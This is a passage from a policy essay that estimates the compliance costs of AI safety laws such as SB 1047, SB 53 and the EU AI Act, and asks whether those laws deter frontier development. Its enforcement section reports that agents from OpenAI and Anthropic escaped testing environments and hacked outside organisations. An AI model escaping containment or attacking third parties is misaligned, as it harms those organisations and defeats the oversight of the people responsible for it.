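The last row assumes that the final run is a tenth of the developer's R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. The 32% figure combines the cheapest run the bill could cover with 60 testing staff and 15 auditors, which only a much larger developer would need. Excluding testing, which most large developers were already doing, the total falls to between $0.5 million and $14 million. Costs near the low end would hardly have affected a decision to spend $100 million on training, but costs near the high end might have mattered to a developer with only one model.

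The table leaves out the shutdown capability because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off, so having the capability costs little. Anthropic, for example, disabled two models worldwide in June 2026 after a federal order. Using the capability can cost a developer a lot in lost sales.

Security costs are harder to dismiss than the bill's other costs. The bill required "reasonable" protections that took account of sophisticated attackers, and a court might have expected defences against leading state agencies. Creative Strategies estimates a 20% to 30% premium for confidential computing, which would add $20 million to $30 million to a $100 million training run and pay for only part of that protection. A requirement to meet RAND's highest security level could have cost far more than everything in the table. Andreessen Horowitz listed cybersecurity among the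 burdensome duties but did not single it out, although it may have been the most expensive.

The ban on unreasonably risky releases could also have delayed a model. Such a delay would have cost less in 2024 than it would now. Two weeks of Anthropic's entire revenue that year was about $15 million, and two weeks of OpenAI's was about $140 million.

The claim that these costs would fall on start-ups is weak. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even early-stage start-ups routinely have training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that many had raised more than $100 million from investors. A company can raise that much without spending it all on the compute for one model. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax and Z.ai, which both had total budgets of several hundred million dollars, each spent around $30 million in a year on final training runs for all their models.

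The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B, exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold did not apply to them because their developers had trained them from scratch, and they were below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that did apply. The firm argued more convincingly that cheaper computing would bring more models over the compute threshold in the future, but the bill also had a $100 million cost test, which would still have exempted runs that cost less than that. The *Guide* expected a 10^26 FLOP run to cost less than $100 million by 2027, in which case the cost test would have determined which models the bill covered.

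### Why uncertain liability can deter

A developer cannot budget for liability the way it can for paperwork, whose cost it can estimate in advance, knowing that it will not grow a hundredfold. Liability depends on an event that may never happen and on a court's later judgement of whether the developer took enough care.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a $5 billion disaster for which a court holds the developer responsible. The expected cost is $5 million a year, which is within the range for paperwork, testing and audits. But if the company's lawyers think the chance could be between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred, the expected cost is between $0.5 million and $50 million a year. If the disaster happened, the company would lose the $5 billion all at once, which most start-ups could not survive. More testing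 reduces the chance of a disaster, but the company still doesn't know how much testing a court will consider enough, so the only certain way to avoid the liability is not to release the model.

SB 1047 offered no guaranteed protection to developers that followed their own protocols. Courts would have had to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models. The bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive". A developer's legal position could therefore have worsened because a competitor adopted a better protocol. This would have given developers a reason to keep improving their protocols, which supporters wanted, but it would have made the cost of compliance harder to predict.

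SB 1047 would have added only part of the liability that developers would have faced under it. The *Guide* pointed out that a company that carelessly helps to cause mass casualties can already be sued for negligence. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts limit claims against software companies, citing a California case about "pure economic loss". That case helps a developer when a customer loses money, but not when its model contributes to deaths or destroys the property of people who have no contract with the developer. If existing law would already produce three quarters of the $5 million expected cost in the example, the bill would add $1.25 million.

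Some fears about the bill also went beyond its text. Start-ups claimed in a letter that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The criminal risk came from having to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and Andreessen Horowitz itself acknowledged that perjury must be wilful. The August amendments removed that penalty. Mistaken fears can still deter investors, though, and a developer may need to pay for legal advice to dispel them.

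### Open models

Li argued that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could delete. The June text was ambiguous about whether the shutdown duty covered copies outside the developer's control. It excluded such copies of derivatives, but did not repeat the limit for the original model. The final bill applied the limit to both, so a developer would not have had to disable copies that other people had downloaded. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that this limit and the $10 million fine-tuning threshold reflected concerns from the open-source community.

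A more serious problem was that a developer had to consider what its model could do after other people modified it, and they can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply. If a model could help make a biological weapon without its safeguards, its developer might have been unable to publish the weights legally, however much it spent on compliance. Bengio, who supported the bill, acknowledged that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Whether preventing such a release counts as harm to innovation or as the bill's purpose depends on how dangerous the release would be.

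The bill also left unclear who would be responsible for a cheap modification to a model. According to the *Guide*, the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. But the clause in the final text that defined a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" refers to fine-tuning that costs *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that clause leaves out the cheap modifications that worried both sides. A company about to release a large open model would have needed a court or a new amendment to settle the question.

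Only developers that could spend $100 million on a model faced this problem directly, and in 2024 few of them published their weights. Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold. But universities and start-ups build on models they could not afford to train, so they could still have lost out if a company such as Meta had stopped publishing its largest models. Developers' compliance budgets would not include that loss. In a joint letter with the open-source AI organisations Hugging Face and EleutherAI, Mozilla (2024) expressed concern about such effects but also saw potential benefits in the bill.

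### Leaving California

Representative Zoe Lofgren warned in a letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI quoted her warning in its own letter. Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it was headquartered (Fortune, 2024).

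Andreessen Horowitz disputed this. It noted that the bill never specified that a developer had to do business in California to be covered, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. On this reading, a company could avoid the bill by leaving California. The final text still did not specify the bill's geographic reach, so each side was predicting what a court would decide.

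If Wiener was right, a developer could not have avoided the law by moving, only by giving up its Californian customers. If those customers brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue (an invented share), giving them up would have cost the company $39 million in 2024 and would cost about $8 billion a year at its October 2026 revenue rate. The 2024 figure is close to the high estimate for compliance, so the threat to leave was more credible then than it would be now.

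If Andreessen Horowitz was right, a developer would have compared the cost of compliance and liability with the cost of moving. Moving 1,000 employees at a hypothetical $50,000 each would cost $50 million, more than a year of compliance in the high case, and some employees would resign rather than move. OpenAI's letter described California as home to many of the industry's leading developers and researchers. Departures would therefore hurt the state, but a company that left would also find it harder to hire those researchers.

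The firm listed Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities outside California, but none of them did so because of an AI safety law. The examples show that technology companies can move, but they don't show that duties costing a few million dollars would cause them to.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size and cost instead of actual risk, and he did not base his veto on an estimate of compliance costs. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he warned that the bill's approach could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally or more dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that the bill ignored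 whether a company used its AI in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

One of these objections implies that the bill should also have covered dangerous small models, and the other that it should have exempted large models doing harmless work. Newsom was also concerned about innovation, but the veto is not evidence that SB 1047 would have deterred it. He wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if it rested on "empirical evidence and science", Legal Dive reported. He then asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on a later law.

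### Development under the later laws

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is closer to the framework Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than to SB 1047, because it largely lets developers decide what their safety plans contain. It does not ban risky releases or require audits or a shutdown capability. Its 15-day deadline for most incident reports is the one Anthropic requested in 2024, and its maximum penalty is a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million training run.

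Anthropic supported SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, and in 2025 it again warned of significant costs without giving an amount. SB 53 lacked most of the provisions that critics of SB 1047 had attacked, so the Chamber's opposition is a poor guide to how burdensome a particular law is.

Large developers have continued to release models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic released at least five between June and September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were nearly three times its total for 2025. The main interruptions followed security incidents and a federal export-control order. No frontier developer seems to have announced that it was leaving California because of SB 53. A developer's headquarters only partly shows where it works, though, because developers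 already train models elsewhere, as OpenAI appears to have done in Arizona with GPT-4.5.

This record is evidence against the claim that any state safety law would stop frontier development. It cannot show what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 lacks the liability and the release ban that were most likely to deter developers. It is also too rough to reveal a small effect of SB 53. Anthropic's operating expenses grew about 3.8-fold in 2025, before the law applied, and were on course to grow about 3.6-fold in 2026. If the law had reduced 2026 spending by 5%, that would account for the difference, but so could changes in chip prices, customer demand or the timing of contracts, and easily.

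There is also no good comparison group. The largest American developers all serve Californian customers, so none of them shows what a developer would have done without the law. Published accounts cover only the projects that went ahead, so they omit start-ups that nobody founded and open models that a company decided to keep private.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 provide even less evidence, because their duties begin in 2027 or later. The original RAISE bill was the closest successor to SB 1047. Its maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million matched SB 1047's for a $100 million training run, but New York cut them and removed the release ban and audits before the law took effect. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and developers kept raising money and releasing models afterwards. From 2028, SB 315's audits should produce the first real prices for one of SB 1047's main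 duties, but they will not show how developers would have responded to SB 1047's liability rules.

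## Claims that the EU rules would deter development

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, so predictions about them can be compared with what developers did next. These predictions differed from those about SB 1047. Critics mostly warned that Europe's own developers would fall behind and that Europeans would get new models late. Few claimed that the rules would stop OpenAI or Google from building a model.

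### A figure for the wrong systems

People often discuss the cost of the EU AI Act using figures for high-risk systems, such as the 2021 estimate that the Act could add up to 17% to a system's cost. Applying 17% to Epoch AI's $346 million estimate for training GPT-4.5 would give a compliance cost of $59 million.

That result is wrong because the 17% comes from dividing about €30,000 of compliance work by €170,000, the assumed cost of a typical high-risk system. The same work would not cost a thousand times more just because training the model did, and €30,000 is only about 0.01% of GPT-4.5's $346 million training cost. But that percentage is also wrong for GPT-4.5, because Articles 53 and 55 require different work. The Future Society's compliance estimate for a 10^26 FLOP model, about $1.5 million, would be 0.4% of the training cost. The high estimate for testing one model, $18 million, would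 be 5%.

### Objections from 2023 to 2025

France and Germany tried to keep binding duties on models out of the Act in November 2023, near the end of the negotiations. In a joint paper with Italy, they proposed that developers of foundation models (the term then used for general-purpose models) follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The law itself would regulate the uses of AI. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, also wanted the EU to regulate applications instead of models.

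Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December anyway. Days later, President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Mistral released Mistral Large less than three months after the agreement. If Epoch AI's rough estimate is right, the model was just above the EU's compute threshold, so the coming duties did not persuade Mistral to stay below it, though they were still about a year and a half away.

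In July 2025, 46 executives, including the heads of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the EU rules, according to SpaceDaily. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group, published their open letter, "Stop the Clock", which asked for the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In the passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the executives complained of uncertainty because the duties for general-purpose models would begin in August and the Code of Practice had not been published.

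The complaint about timing was fair. The Commission had planned to publish the Code in May and did so on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. But most of the named companies build cars, aircraft or machines, or run airlines, and would mainly use other firms' models. Their support for a pause is therefore weak evidence of what it costs to train a frontier model under the rules.

At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesman Thomas Regnier said there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the law set the deadlines. In practice developers had more time than this suggests, because the Commission could not enforce the model duties until August 2026 and accepted that signatories might need time to carry out some measures, such as those on cybersecurity.

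Mistral and ASML both signed the letter. Mistral then signed the Code, and in September 2025, about five weeks after the duties began, ASML announced that it would invest €1.3 billion in Mistral. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for a model at the EU threshold is less than 0.1% of that sum. ASML might have invested more without the rules, but they did not stop it from investing this much in a developer they cover.

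Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. On 18 July 2025 the company's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also predicted that the Code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" (OODA Loop, *Meta says it won't sign Europe AI agreement*). Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

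Google signed the code but warned, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals or the exposure of trade secrets "could chill European model development and deployment". Kroet (2025) attributed the statement to Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, and dated it to 30 July.

xAI announced the next day that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It described other parts of the Act and Code as harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions as overreach.

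### Who signed, and how the EU replied

The Code had 26 initial signatories, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai were not on the list. Many of the 21 are small companies that probably train no model with systemic risk, so which companies signed matters more than how many did.

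The Commission's main reply to the companies was that showing compliance by signing and following the Code would involve less paperwork and give them more legal certainty than devising another method. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the Code "aligned with their needs", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. More than 1,000 stakeholders had taken part in writing the Code.

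Some lawmakers behind the Act thought the companies had already won too much. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations, said model providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse for not following the Code. He and four other members complained of weaker risk assessment and late cuts to public transparency. They also objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, although Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

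The experts who drafted the Code partly addressed the concern about burden by intending its safety chapter for only 5 to 15 providers. That reassures most companies, but not those that build frontier models. As for those companies, Prović argues that the Code mostly formalises existing international norms, with copyright as the notable exception.

### Safety duties and copyright duties

The table separates what the critics objected to from what they did about the safety chapter.

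| Critic | Main objection | Response to the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Mistral, 2023 | Any binding duties on models | Mistral signed in 2025 |
| European executives, July 2025 | Too little time and no Code yet | Mistral signed; most train no frontier models |
| Meta, July 2025 | Legal uncertainty and overreach | Refused |
| Google, July 2025 | Copyright, slower approvals, trade secrets | Signed |
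| xAI, July 2025 | Copyright and harm to innovation | Signed |

xAI's choice is the most informative, because it could accept or reject each chapter separately. It accepted the one with the testing, security and incident reports, which for a frontier developer involves the most work, and rejected the two on transparency and copyright. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, drew a similar distinction. In a press release quoted by IAPP, it still called the Code too prescriptive, but said that the final version had streamlined the safety measures and made those on copyright complaints and opt-outs worse.

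The copyright chapter restricts what a developer can train on. Signatories' web crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not copy. They must also not bypass paywalls, and must skip sites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data whether or not they sign the Code.

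Copyright claims can cost a developer much more than safety paperwork. A published summary may show authors and publishers that a developer used their work, which helps them sue. Anthropic's 2025 settlement of an American lawsuit over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, about ten times the high estimate for testing ten models. The settlement was not a cost of the EU rules, but it helps explain why a developer might fear disclosure more than a safety test.

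None of these critics seems to have published an estimate of how many euros or hours the model duties would require. The largest number in their statements is the €1.4 trillion a year that Google claims AI could add to the European economy by 2034. Google did not say how much of that gain the Code would put at risk.

Objections to the safety duties were also less specific than objections to the copyright duties. Kaplan predicted that the rules would throttle frontier models, but he did not name the test or safeguard that would do so. Google came closest to a claim about delay with its phrase "steps that slow approvals", but a developer that has finished its own risk assessment doesn't have to wait for the Commission to approve the model.

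### Whether a model is built or only offered elsewhere

A developer normally trains a model once and sells it around the world. It can avoid the EU rules by not offering the model in the EU, so the rules are more likely to affect where it sells the model than whether it builds one.

A developer can stay out of the EU if complying with its rules is too expensive, so the most it can lose because of the rules is what it would have earned there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $400 million to develop and would bring in $1 billion after running costs, including $150 million from the EU. If compliance costs $20 million, the developer sells the model in the EU. If compliance costs $200 million, the developer stays out and loses the $150 million, but the model still brings in $850 million, more than twice what it cost to develop.

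A European developer would find it harder to leave the EU market. If 70% of the $1 billion came from the EU, sales elsewhere would bring in only $300 million, which would not cover the cost of development. The developer would then have to comply or give up the model, and it would give up the model only if compliance cost more than $600 million. A less profitable model would be easier to deter. If it brought in only $415 million in total, an obligation costing $20 million would make it unprofitable.

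The warnings about deterrence are therefore more plausible for companies like Mistral than for American developers, which fits the pattern of resistance in 2023. The Americans can credibly threaten to release late in Europe, and Prović mentions that providers have made such threats. But carrying them out is expensive. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, which announced its intention to sign the code, OpenAI said that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers.

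Copyright duties are different because they affect the training itself. A developer can write a European safety report about a model it has already finished, but it can't easily remove a book or a website from that model. If it follows the Code's crawling rules for Europe, it must either train one model on the narrower data for all its customers or pay to train a second, so a European duty could change what it builds for the whole world.

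### Releases delayed or withheld in Europe

Since the start of 2025, several AI products have reached Europeans late or not at all. The table lists prominent cases and the rule that the company or regulator blamed in each case.

| Product | What happened | Rule blamed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Italy blocked it in January 2025 | Privacy law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Reached the EU in February 2025, nearly three months after the US | OpenAI named no specific law |
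| Meta AI assistant | Launched in March 2025, after Meta postponed a 2024 launch | Privacy law, over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived at the end of March 2025, five months after the US | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Licence of April 2025 denied rights to companies and individuals based in the EU | No reason in the licence |
| Apple's live translation for AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, three months late | Digital Markets Act |
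| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unavailable worldwide for 19 days in June 2026 | American export-control law |

Llama 4 comes closest to supporting the claim that EU rules keep frontier models out of Europe. People in the EU could still use products that contained the model, but European companies could not build on it directly. When Meta first withheld a model of this type in 2024, it blamed unpredictable European regulation in general, while journalists traced the problem mainly to privacy law and training data. Meta may also have been considering the EU's upcoming obligations for AI models, but it did not say so.

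The timing also makes the model duties less likely to be the main cause. They took effect on 2 August 2025, after all but the last two cases had begun. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere. No developer seems to have publicly blamed Article 53 or 55 for keeping a particular model out of the EU.

Unexplained delays are harder to find, because a company may release a model in the United States and say only that other regions will follow. In September 2026 the Commission declined to discuss which versions of advanced models were available in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Comparing US and EU release dates for models launched before and after August 2025 would be a better test than relying on company statements. Delays could be attributed to the AI rules only if the gap between those dates widened for general-purpose models in particular, since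 privacy and competition law delay other products too.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can ask for documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office can also evaluate a model before release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

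The EU's simplification law, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for the duties for AI models, and it does not seem to have changed their substance. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603310073*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, had proposed pausing the whole framework, including the rules for models, and giving the AI Office a legal mandate to take innovation into account.

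The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

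The Commission initially named none of the companies that received its requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

The number of letters about training data suggests that compliance with the disclosure duty is uneven. Some recipients may be resisting disclosure to avoid lawsuits, and others may be small companies that did not realise the duty applied to them. Answering a letter costs little compared with testing. If a reply took 500 hours of outside lawyers' time at the hypothetical $1,500 an hour used earlier, it would cost $750,000.

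The safety questions became more pointed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outside organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials as saying that both companies had told the Commission about incidents before the incidents became public. But Virkkunen later said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

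The agents in these incidents escaped during tests, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that break out of a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act covers only models on the European market, a developer could avoid some duties by keeping a model for internal use. If it also covers unreleased models, a developer might not be able to avoid the rules entirely by staying out of the European market, and the rules could affect development more directly.

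By early December 2026 the Commission did not seem to have fined any developer or ordered any model off the market under these rules. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. The Future Society and other groups have urged EU leaders to use evaluations, removal from the market and fines as well. Developers have therefore had to cover the cost of answering questions so far, but they can only guess how much losing a case would cost.

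Developers may not know for a long time whether they will be fined. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, and under draft rules any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). With a longer period, a developer has to keep more evidence and may have to warn investors about a possible fine for years.

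### The maximum fine

The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's rules for models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% top rate that the Indian Express gave when it reported on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic applies to practices the Act bans outright.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Its maximum fine would therefore be:

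3% × $200 billion = $6 billion

The earlier estimates for testing ten models and for a year's paperwork total $9 million to $154 million. This excludes security costs, and it excludes audits because the EU has no general audit duty. Meta's maximum fine is 39 times the high estimate. Even if Meta could save the full $154 million by ignoring the duties, complying would cost less on average if the chance of a maximum fine were above 2.6%.

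The maximum fine can rise quickly for a growing company because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic could have been fined at most $138 million in 2026, slightly less than the high estimate of what a year of compliance costs. In 2027 its maximum will be at least $1 billion, based on its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone. The maximum is never less than €15 million, so a small developer with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of it.

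Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. That was roughly 2.5% of the maximum, which is 10% of turnover, or about $40 billion for Google's parent company. The same fraction of Meta's $6 billion maximum would be $150 million, almost equal to the high estimate for a year of compliance. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives developers another reason to sign it.

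An order to withdraw a model could cost more than a fine. At its October 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would lose about $156 million for each week that all its models were unavailable in the EU, if the EU accounted for a tenth of its revenue (a share invented for illustration). That weekly loss would be more than the largest fine the company could have received that year.
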